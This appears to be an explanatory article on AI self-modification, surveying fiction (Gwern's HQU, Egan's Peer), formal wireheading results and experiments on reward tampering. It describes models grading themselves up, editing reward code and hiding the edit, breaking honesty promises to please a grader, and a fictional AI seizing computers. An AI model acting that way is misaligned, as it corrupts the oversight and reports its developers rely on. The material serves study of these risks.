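# Fiction and thought experiments about AI that edits its own source code

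## What it means for a machine to edit its own code

Self-modification is a change an agent makes to the code, weights or settings that determine its own later behaviour. An agent is any system that takes in information and picks actions, such as a chess program or a robot. Science fiction has used the idea for decades. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have debated it since at least the late 1950s, mostly whether such an agent would keep getting smarter and whether it would still pursue the purpose its makers built it for.

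The stories and thought experiments tend to follow a pattern. An agent gains write access to itself, so it can alter the files it runs on as well as read them. It makes a change that looks like an improvement, perhaps faster planning or a simpler goal, but the change also affects a part it did not intend to touch. In the worse versions, the agent cannot fix the problem because the judgement it would need to do so has also changed.

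A machine can modify itself even if no programmer chose to give it write access to its code. In the mathematical paper *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) include as examples a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. In both cases, the machine's own action changes how it behaves afterwards.

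### The parts an agent can edit

Imagine a program that schedules deliveries for a courier firm with forty vans. All day it takes in orders, traffic reports and the vans' positions, and sends each driver their next address. It has five parts that it might edit.

One part of itself that a machine can edit is its policy, the rule it uses to pick its next action based on what has happened so far. Everitt and colleagues write this as a function π from histories to actions, where a history lists everything the agent has done and observed. Suppose a delivery scheduler's policy is to redo the whole plan whenever new information comes in, and it edits this rule to keep the morning's plan unless a van falls twenty minutes behind. The computing bill drops. But cancellations only took effect through the constant replanning, so drivers now ring the doorbells of people who cancelled at nine.

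Ordinary learning does not count as a policy edit in this sense. If the scheduler learns that a bridge jams on Fridays and starts routing around it, its behaviour changes, but it still uses the same rule for turning observations into routes. Everitt and colleagues likewise treat a standard learning algorithm as following a single policy throughout, even though the move it would make in a given position changes as it learns.

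The world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen. The scheduler's world model forecasts how long each trip will take, and its forecasts run about ten per cent too long. The program replaces this model with a more accurate one and leaves its goal and planning rule unchanged. The new forecasts remove the slack from the timetable. Drivers had been using that slack to eat lunch and to catch up after hold-ups, so by mid-afternoon one late van makes six others late.

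An agent's utility function is the rule it uses to score possible outcomes, and it formally defines the agent's goal. The scheduler might score a day by adding one point for each parcel delivered on time and subtracting a tenth of a point for each kilometre driven. Formally, a function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the sum u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. A self-modification that changes u is a goal edit. If the scheduler deletes the distance term because it slows the calculation, it starts sending half-empty vans across the city to deliver single parcels, and those days score highly because distance no longer counts.

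After a goal edit, the agent's own score does not show that anything went wrong. If the agent had used its old score to judge the edit in advance, it would have had a reason to keep the distance term. This is the core of Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument for goal preservation, the tendency of an agent to protect its present goals from change because changed goals would serve the present ones less well. An agent's goals can also change without a deletion, through value drift, a gradual change in what an agent pursues that nobody intended at any single step. For example, twenty small speed-ups might each round the distance term down a little until it hardly counts.

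The reward signal is a number the agent receives, which its makers intend to measure how well it is doing. For the scheduler, this is the share of parcels that the drivers' scanners logged as on time, which it receives every evening. If the scheduler breaks into the scanner database and marks every parcel as on time, it is wireheading, which means manipulating the reward signal or the evidence behind it instead of doing the task.

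Stories often treat wireheading and the goal edit as the same thing. Everitt and colleagues don't count wireheading as self-modification, because it corrupts an input that reaches the agent from outside. They illustrate the goal edit with a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and for wins. The program finds a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and uses it to reset its utility function to return 1 whatever happens on the board. The reward still accurately reflects the game, but the program no longer uses it. The two are easy to confuse because the usual set-up in reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the utility function equal to the latest reward, u = r, so tampering with either one can produce the maximum score.

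An edit that only makes the code faster comes closest to being harmless. Everitt and colleagues mention that designers might well want to permit changes that speed up computation and leave behaviour essentially identical. Suppose the scheduler rewrites its inner loop and runs fifty times as fast. It still computes the same plan from the same inputs. But its policy is to replan whenever it can, which the old code could do only once every ten minutes. The new code replans every twelve seconds, so drivers receive three new destinations before they reach the first junction.

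The parts are less separate than they look in this list. In the formal model, each action is a pair (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world at time t and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will use at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself always picks πₜ₊₁ = πₜ. When an agent edits its goal, the second element is a new utility function, uₜ₊₁, and the new policy follows from it. Conversely, at least in the simple case without self-modification, one can write a utility function for any policy that gives the highest value only to the actions that policy picks. So someone watching the vans could not tell from their routes alone whether the scheduler had changed its rule or its goal.

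The model also assumes that the agent can make any edit at any moment and knows what each edit will do to it. Everitt and colleagues say later work should relax the second assumption, and the stories depend on it being false. The scheduler, for example, knew which forecasts it was replacing but did not know about lunch.

### Rewriting a program, retraining a network, building a successor

"Editing its own code" covers at least three processes in fiction, and they differ in who does the changing and in what remains afterwards.

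In the simplest case, a program changes its own text. A scheduler, for example, opens its source file, alters a line and restarts. The change can be arbitrarily small, and restoring a copy of the old file undoes it.

A neural network's weights, the learned numbers inside it, determine its behaviour, as source code determines an ordinary program's. Normally a separate training program sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting many weights at once to reduce it. Engineers, not the network, start that program and choose the examples. Retraining is self-modification only when the agent itself starts the training or chooses the data. An agent built on a network can also leave its weights unchanged and edit its scaffold, the ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, as some current self-editing systems do.

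An agent's "successor" can be either the later version of it that results from an edit or a wholly new agent, and the difference matters to an agent that cares about its own survival. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested that it could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In a footnote, he raised the possibility that a brain above a certain number of neurons would be "mentally unbalanced", much as firms and countries can grow too large to organise. Good did not put much weight on this, but it is an early version of the scene in which an upgrade brings an unplanned change in temperament.

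One practical advantage of building a separate successor is that the original program can still compare the two by the old standard. If the scheduler overwrites itself instead of building a second scheduler in a test folder, only the new version is left to judge the result.

### Reading weights is unlike reading source code

Fictional machines often inspect their own minds and see how they work, which is plausible for an ordinary program. If someone wrote a scheduler's source code so that other people could maintain it, a search for "distance" will find the line about distance.

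A network has no such line. Suppose a very small one forecasts delays. A single unit computes h = 2 × rain + 1 × rush hour, where each input is 1 or 0, and the network predicts a delay of 5h minutes on the bridge and 3h minutes on the ring road. On a wet rush hour h is 3, so the forecasts are 15 and 9 minutes. According to the records, the ring road forecast is right, but the bridge delay is really 10 minutes. The scheduler lowers the weight on rain from 2 to 1. Now h is 2 and the bridge forecast is correct at 10, but the ring road forecast has dropped to 6, which is wrong. The edit has also lowered the bridge forecast for wet mornings outside the rush hour from 10 to 5, a case nobody had checked.

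The same repair would have changed one cell in a table of delays. Source code can have this problem too, since many parts of a program can call one shared function, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a large model has billions of unnamed weights, and most take part in many computations at once. An agent with full access to the file can know every number in it without knowing what any of them does. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, and an agent that wanted to edit its weights by hand would first have to do the same research on itself.

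Good made a related point in another note to the 1962 essay. He thought people would tend to say that a machine had made a judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected reinforcement to produce such machines.

### From Good to the seed AI

*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had made the central argument three years earlier, that a good enough machine would start designing a better one, setting off an "explosion" that would end in either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The 1962 essay adds a route, which starts with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton, each step up from the baby costing only a little more. People would then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction", and ask it for a larger and more economical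 design. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The version of the argument that people quote is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

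The first two steps support the claim that the machine would out-design people, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to improve design ability enough to keep the process going, and the definition doesn't guarantee this. Good's machine also designs other machines and need not modify itself. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" whose behaviour his own theory of the brain would partly explain, so it might have had as much trouble understanding itself as any present-day network.

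Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the process as happening within a single agent. His "seed AI" can improve its own intelligence by changing its architecture as well as by learning new facts. It can start out weak, but it must keep improving, which makes it the standard example of recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system builds a more capable next version.

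### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

The speed of this process matters in the scene because a slow one would give the courier firm time to notice drivers at the wrong doors. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question of speed with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a series of blog posts that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky's case starts from what he calls a protected level, the part of a system that makes improvements but stays the same itself. Animals have hardly ever improved the process of natural selection that shaped them. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite itself down to the machine code would have no protected level.

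Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a bond that pays $10 a year. If the holder spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, but if the holder reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky warns that no equation this simple describes a self-improving AI, but he concludes that feeding improvements back into the process that produces them changes the kind of curve. He expects the process either to flatline or to go "FOOM", his term for an explosive rise in capability, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of just the right strength.

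He can point to real cases where self-improvement stalled. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and an optimizing compiler makes the result run faster. An optimizing compiler run on its own source code speeds up once, by perhaps half, and then never again, because the faster version makes the same translations in less time. He argues that a young AI would stall in the same way, so its makers would have to keep improving it themselves until its own improvements are large enough to set off further ones.

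Hanson's first doubt came from a similar attempt by people. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why one isolated machine would be an exception. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", replying that Engelbart's team could improve its software but could not modify its members' own brains. That is a fair explanation of the missing feedback loop, but a weaker answer to the point about small insights, which an AI would also have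 to get from somewhere.

Hanson also tested the theory against history. If changes to the improving process itself drive growth, the largest accelerations should coincide with them. In his reading, the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry each raised growth rates by a similar amount, while writing, which Yudkowsky had ranked among the deep changes, did little for early farmers, few of whom could read. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and that old trends could not settle what a new kind of feedback loop would do. But if the past is a poor guide to self-editing machines, Yudkowsky also has less reason to rely on it, as he does when he argues that evolution met no visible diminishing returns on the way to the human brain.

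The doubt most relevant to the stories appears in one sentence of Hanson and Yudkowsky, where Hanson wrote that a system with full power to change itself need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Gaining write access gives the scheduler no new information about vans, drivers or its own workings.

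## Edits to the reward or the goal

Most edits that a delivery scheduler could make to itself require knowledge it lacks, such as how drivers use the slack in a timetable. But it needs very little knowledge to set its own score to the maximum, whether by marking every parcel as on time or by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Write access alone might be enough for these edits, so the main question is whether an agent would choose to make them.

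### Gwern's Clippy

Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* follows HQU, a program that a researcher at a fictional technology company leaves training overnight. An evolutionary search creates many versions of HQU, tests them on a huge range of games and other tasks, and gives more computing power to the versions that earn more reward. HQU also keeps adjusting its weights while it works and carries the changes over to the next task.

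During the night, HQU acquires the concept of being an agent in a world. It works out that it is being trained on tasks that each have a reward, and that software computes the reward. HQU already knows how to control software, because it practiced tuning smaller machine-learning models a lot during training. The reward program is "separate from itself", in Gwern's words, but it runs on the same kind of computer.

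HQU then reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that turns on people to make paperclips. HQU has learned to predict text partly by inferring what the speaker wants, so it can play the part of Clippy well. It imagines the story to the end, where Clippy seizes the computers and sets its own reward higher. HQU runs this imagined future through its reward estimator, the part of the network that predicts how much reward a course of action will bring. The estimate is larger than any reward HQU has ever received. HQU recognises that people would call this wireheading and "just doesn't care". Its choices start to shift towards whatever Clippy would do.

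HQU keeps the same goal throughout this sequence. It scores futures by the reward they bring, both before and after it reads about Clippy. Its world model changes to include the reward program among the things its actions can affect. The scheduler that breaks into the scanner database is in the same position. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, divides such cases further, using a distinction from later work by Everitt between tampering with the reward function and tampering with the inputs it reads. Clippy rewrites the function, whereas the scheduler leaves its formula for counting on-time parcels intact and feeds it false scans.

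At first HQU puts the probability that it is Clippy at only 0.001%, but the imagined reward is large enough to outweigh the low probability. Suppose an ordinary task gives a reward of 1 and Clippy's future gives a million. A 0.001% chance of a million is worth 10, which is more than the task. This only works if the reward has no ceiling, or a very high one. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, utility can't exceed 1 at any step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 no future can be worth more than 10. A 0.001% chance of 10 is worth 0.0001. An HQU with a capped reward would have little reason to gamble on being Clippy, although tampering could still tempt it if it were confident of success.

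The story's account of the reward estimator is less convincing. HQU learned to predict reward from ordinary tasks, and presumably none of them involved anyone taking over the reward program. A learned estimator can err in either direction on a situation unlike its training data, so the massive estimate is not the obvious result Gwern presents it as. The estimator might have predicted nothing unusual, or even a penalty, since HQU's training also included punishments for unsafe actions.

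In the online discussion *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a reader of this and similar stories asked why a superintelligent agent wouldn't just increase its reward number in a loop and lose interest in everything else, which the reader called "bricking" itself. Gwern's answer, in effect, is that a high number is worth having only while the computer stays on, so HQU secures its hardware first.

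### Peer's table legs

In *Permutation City*, Egan (1994) imagined a mind that changes what satisfies it. Peer is a Copy, the novel's term for a simulated person living in a computer-generated environment. He has an "exoself", software that surrounds his simulated mind and imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals. In the best-known passage he is carving table legs on a lathe. He has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he proved new results in group theory, before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and before that he spent sixty-seven years on the biochemistry of the human brain. Each pursuit absorbed him completely while it lasted. He expects the exoself to change his vocation before he reaches 200,000 legs, and this doesn't bother him.

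The exoself changes what Peer finds worth doing, which is much closer to a goal edit than to faking a measurement, as the scheduler does when it alters the scans. But Peer still has to carve the table legs to enjoy having carved them, whereas a utility function that always returns 1 requires nothing of the agent. So a goal edit need not leave an agent idle, but it can make the agent lose interest in what it used to care about, as happened to Peer, who was once interested in the other inhabitants of his world and now prefers to think about table legs.

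Yudkowsky called the passage "utterly horrifying" in *Complex Novelty*, an essay on what would make a very long life worth living. He argued that if Peer is willing to make table legs fascinating, he might as well modify himself to enjoy noughts and crosses, since each new leg teaches him nothing that the earlier ones didn't. Yudkowsky took the scene to mean that Peer had run out of better things to do. One commenter thought instead that the exoself picked tasks at random, and that the table legs happened to follow some harder ones. Egan says that the changes come at random intervals, so this reading seems at least as good. It also makes the scene stranger, because then nobody, not even Peer, decides what he will care about next.

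Yudkowsky judges Peer's life by standards that Peer no longer holds, and nothing is wrong with that life by the standards Peer has now. An agent deciding whether to make such an edit must also choose between judging it by its current standards and judging it by the ones it would have afterward. This choice is explicit in the formal theory.

### Why a hedonistic agent edits its goal

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that can set its own utility to a constant 1. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on which utility function it uses to judge future moves.

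A hedonistic agent, in their definition, judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The value it gives to an action aₜ, after a history h, is

Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV],

where E is the expected value, uₜ₊₁ is the next utility function's score for what happens, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of everything afterwards, which the agent works out in the same way. The subscript t+1 causes the trouble. Because the action aₜ can include a choice of uₜ₊₁, the agent chooses what to do and how to score it in a single step.

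Theorem 14 in their paper states that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to always choose the utility function that is constantly 1, whatever has happened so far and whatever else the agent does. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A policy that sets utility to 1 at every step reaches that maximum.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that edits its reward function to always return 1 gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without the edit, an agent that averages 0.6 per step gets 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the edit gains it 4 points. The gain is larger for agents that are worse at the task. A beginner that averages 0.1 gains 9, while an agent that averages 0.95 gains only 0.5. An agent that already earned the full reward at every step would gain nothing.

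The answer changes if the agent scores the future with its current utility function. After the edit it would have no reason to pick good moves, so suppose its aimless play earned an average of 0.2. The agent would then value that future at 2, less than the 6 for honest play. Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it judges this way and also foresees how its edits will change its behaviour, and they prove that such an agent has no incentive to make the chess agent's edit.

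This protection would not stop HQU. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out an agent altering the chess program so that it gives a high reward for lost games. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had modelled this possibility in 2011 with a "delusion box". If utility is the latest reward, and the agent can force the reward to 1, then its present utility function also assigns that future a value of 10. An agent whose goal is to receive reward can therefore wirehead without ever changing its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, draws the broader implication that such an agent treats the process that sets its goals, including the people involved, as another part of the environment to shape.

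Theorem 14 identifies the highest-scoring choice for an optimal agent under a particular definition of value. It can't be used to predict what a training run will produce. Everitt and colleagues still expected the result to matter for real systems, because designers often build them around reinforcement learning. For many years there was little experimental evidence for or against this.

### Letting language models grade themselves

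*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the theorem. It starts from the same calculation. Suppose one action always produces a reward of 1, and honest work produces at most some smaller amount r on average. Then the manipulating action is always worth at least 1 − r more than an honest one (0.4 if r is 0.6), even if the agent acts optimally after the honest step.

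To test this, they trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three arrangements. In the control arrangement, an outside measure of the answer's quality set the reward. In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the "selfgrade" arrangement, the model's grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of one task. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary.

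On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon earned a reward of about 0.95, while its quality on the outside measure was about 0.05. The control model reached about 0.20 on both. The model's grade exceeded its measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. So the models already overrated their summaries when they weren't rewarded for it, and linking the grade to reward widened the gap by roughly 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap under self-grading was only about 0.20.

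Africa and Ting suggest that a vague task makes the guaranteed payoff more attractive early in training, because the model is less likely to earn a high reward by doing the task. This fits the chess agent calculation, in which the weakest player gains most from the edit, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Manipulation didn't always replace the work, since Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The manipulation was about as easy as it could be, because the model only had to write a higher number, and much larger models might behave differently.

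### A button that removes the need

Metoyer's experiment is closer to Peer's situation. It puts simple agents in a small grid world where they have to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent gets a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal. It also has needs to explore, to grasp things and to open things. These three needs grow over time, and the agent earns reward for relieving them. Metoyer then turned an unused action into a button that resets all three needs to zero.

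The design limits how much reward an agent can earn from the button alone. Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, and the "drive" is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in drive, so the total over an episode is the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75, however often it presses the button. In a check of 200 layouts, Metoyer found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and reaching the goal.

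The trained agents didn't find that solution. With the button available, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, none of the 20 runs succeeded with the button, and all 20 did without it. When Metoyer replayed the final agents from the first task, they scored around 0.7, which is close to the maximum for an agent that never reaches the goal and less than half the score for solving the task.

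Metoyer says these agents failed to learn the task, which fits the details better than calling them addicts. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and when the needs grew slowly they pressed the button less often than an agent choosing actions at random would have. The reward formula may explain why they failed. Without the button, picking up the key and opening the door both relieve a need, so the rewards lead the agent along the right route. When the needs are already near zero, those steps earn almost no reward. In one comparison, all 20 runs succeeded with the needs and no button, 11 of 20 succeeded without the needs, and only 1 of 20 succeeded with both the needs and the button.

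A penalty of 0.1 per press brought the success rate back to 20 out of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3 out of 20. This is encouraging for designers who can penalize tampering, though they would first have to know which action to penalize. The experiment also shows that a trained agent can be far from optimal. Tampering is optimal for the hedonistic chess player, but in the grid world the optimal policy still does the task, and training mostly failed to produce that policy.

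### Giving a model access to its reward code

The agent did not edit code in either experiment. An earlier study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a language model that chance. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that had learned minor forms of cheating would go on to a serious one without being trained to do so. The model worked through a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. An early task rewarded it for agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. In the last, it had access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

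The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials it also altered a file to hide the edit. A comparison model that Anthropic trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering users reduced the tampering considerably but didn't end it, and adding the usual harmlessness training made no significant difference.

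The set-up made tampering more likely than in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty in the earlier tasks, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the tampering did not affect what the model learned, because the files it edited played no part in its actual training. The result shows that small kinds of cheating can occasionally lead a model to edit its reward. But the model left the reward alone more than 99.8% of the time, which does not fit easily with the picture of an agent that takes the maximum reward as soon as it can.

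### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that there was no good reason to expect trained AI systems to be "reward optimizers". *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A system rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. On his site, TurnTrout, Turner wrote that many people expect very capable trained systems to be like this, and that he strongly disagreed.

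Turner's argument depends on what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, the method that Africa and Ting used, the model produces an answer, and the training program compares its reward with a running average of earlier rewards. If the average is 0.6, the program adjusts the weights to make an answer that receives 0.9 more likely and one that receives 0.4 less likely. The model doesn't have to receive the reward as input or represent it in any way. Turner describes reward as "chiseling cognition" into the network. Reward shapes what the network does, but the network may end up pursuing something other than reward.

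The self-grading result fits this account even if the model had no desire for reward. As long as the model's grades varied, the training program would make the higher ones more common. The scheduler is also an ambiguous case. If its makers had trained it on the share of parcels that scanned as on time, it might have learned to get parcels to doors or to get good scans. While the scanners are accurate, both goals lead to the same deliveries and the same reward, so training wouldn't favor either one, but only a scheduler that wanted good scans would have a motive to break into the database.

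The objection is narrower than its title suggests. In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of having it predict and compare outcomes. REINFORCE and PPO are both such methods, and Metoyer used PPO. HQU instead simulates possible futures and compares their predicted rewards. Gwern likens its estimator to MuZero, a real game-playing program that plans with a learned model.

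The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern, disagreeing with Turner, argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The post's writer asked for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is. Gwern seems to be right almost by definition about a system that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward. But such a system maximises its learned prediction, which may or may not rise when it simulates someone tampering with the reward program.

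HQU also differs from most trained models in that it keeps learning while it acts. A model whose training has ended acts on whatever goals it has, and reward no longer changes it. As *two notions of a goal* points out, an agent that keeps learning acts on its goals while reward continues to change it. If HQU tampered with its reward and the reward increased, its learning process would immediately strengthen its tendency to tamper. It could begin with no interest in reward and become a reward optimizer after a few successful attempts.

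### What Turner changed his mind about

In a later essay on his site, TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that an agent has not learned about reward early in training, so training would strengthen other motives first, much as children come to care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. This doesn't hold for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may already have thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen. The text also includes claims that clever AIs always try to maximise their reward, and Turner thinks the models may come to apply this description to themselves. HQU does something similar when it reads about Clippy.

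Turner still expects ordinary training not to produce a reward optimizer. He argues that most of what people call reward hacking is something different. For example, a model may write the expected answers into its code to pass a set of tests, which is an unintended way to score well but leaves the scoring itself unchanged. He counts the 2024 Anthropic study as evidence for his view, giving the number of tampering cases as 8 in 33,000. Anthropic reports 45 in 32,768, but that rate is also tiny, so his point still holds.

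Turner has also said he would be proved wrong if someone published a system that, across varied tasks, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. The preference would have to come from standard training, and the system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The test is demanding, partly because, as Turner concedes, different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might only mean that it is trying to do well.

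Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around part of that difficulty in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and watched whether its behaviour changed to match. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, using thousands of documents in all. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. A model that does what its developers want should follow the leaders in both cases, while one that seeks reward should follow the grader. The method correctly identified whom a model was trying to please when the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a particular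 party.

They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 model at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In coding tests about trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's sensitivity to the grader also rose during training. The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained and that had learned to cheat on tests. Those versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

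These results are the best evidence so far against the reassuring reading of Turner's objection, that a trained model never thinks about reward. The late version of o3 evidently had some idea of what its grader would reward, and its honesty depended heavily on that idea. But the study covers mainly coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, and its method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

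The study doesn't meet Turner's test either. In the promise experiment, the grader gave the model an incentive to lie by rewarding it for finishing the task, so earning the reward also meant doing the task. HQU had to choose between doing its tasks and taking over the program that scores them, and Højmark and colleagues didn't offer o3 that choice.

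## Would a self-editing agent keep its values?

HQU takes over its reward program without ever changing its goal. A different worry is that an agent starts with a goal its makers are happy with, improves itself many times, and ends up pursuing something else. There is a fairly simple reason to expect an agent to avoid this, and most later work on the question is about when that reason fails.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

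Yudkowsky used a thought experiment about Gandhi to explain why a self-editing agent would keep its values. Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what it does and doesn't want anyone to die, so he refuses it. He might be glad afterward if he took it, but he makes the decision based on the values he has now.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however its makers built the system. Such a system can change its own software, and the effects last for the rest of its existence. A faster algorithm helps with every later task, while a subtle change to the goal makes the system do worse at all of them, judged by its current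 goal.

Omohundro therefore expected these systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also expected them to write out any goals their makers had left implicit in the code, so that later versions would know what to preserve when making their own edits. In his example, an arsonist suggests to an agent that loves books that it adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent did so, it would then work against what it had wanted.

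The argument assumes that the agent can foresee how an edit will change its behaviour, judges the result by its current goal, and reasons well enough to act on that judgement. Gandhi, for example, would take the pill if it were mislabelled as aspirin. He might also take it if he judged the future by how satisfied his future self would be with it, or if he were too confused to follow his own reasoning.

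It also assumes that the agent already has a settled goal. Omohundro argued that agents will tend to acquire one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Competitors who notice such an inconsistency can exploit it, but a self-improving agent would search for its own inconsistencies in advance and remove them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, likewise describes agents that clarify their goals and then protect them.

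But the traveller can break the circle only by giving up one of the three preferences, and has no consistent ranking to use in choosing which. An agent with muddled goals could change them a great deal while making them consistent, and the argument would then apply to whatever goals resulted. This looks like a serious gap for present systems, since nobody writes an explicit utility function into a language model.

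### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro listed three circumstances in which an agent with a clear goal would still edit it, but he thought two of them were unlikely to matter much in practice. In one, the goal refers to itself, such as maximising the time during which the stored utility function reads zero. In the other, the utility function takes up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use.

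He found the remaining case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting. Suppose a rival firm's vans keep taking the courier firm's loading bay. The scheduler could threaten to block the rival's depot for a day, but doing so would make thirty of its own parcels late, so the rival doesn't believe the threat. The scheduler then adds a term rewarding retaliation to its utility function and shows the rival its code. The rival now believes the threat and stays away, so more parcels arrive on time.

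The scheduler used its old goal to approve this edit, so the case doesn't contradict the argument. But the edit leaves the firm with a scheduler that now wants revenge and would block the depot even when doing so achieved nothing. A threat of shutdown could have a similar effect, since an agent might prefer adopting part of its makers' goal to achieving none of its own. These incentives depend on other parties being able to read the agent's goal and check that the agent hasn't changed it back.

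People also do things they know will change their values, such as having children or going to university. Some of these choices fit the argument well enough, because the person wants a child more than to keep their present priorities. Others suggest that people want to become wiser without knowing in advance what a wiser person would want. An agent could have a goal that left room for this, because goal preservation only rules out changes that score badly under its present goal, and that goal needn't be narrow.

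### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt and colleagues formalize the argument by comparing three agents. The hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, while the ignorant and realistic agents score it by their present goal. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will make all its later choices, however it edits itself. The realistic agent takes into account that an edited version will choose differently.

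In a slightly simplified notation, the ignorant agent values an action as

Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

and the realistic agent values it as

Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)],

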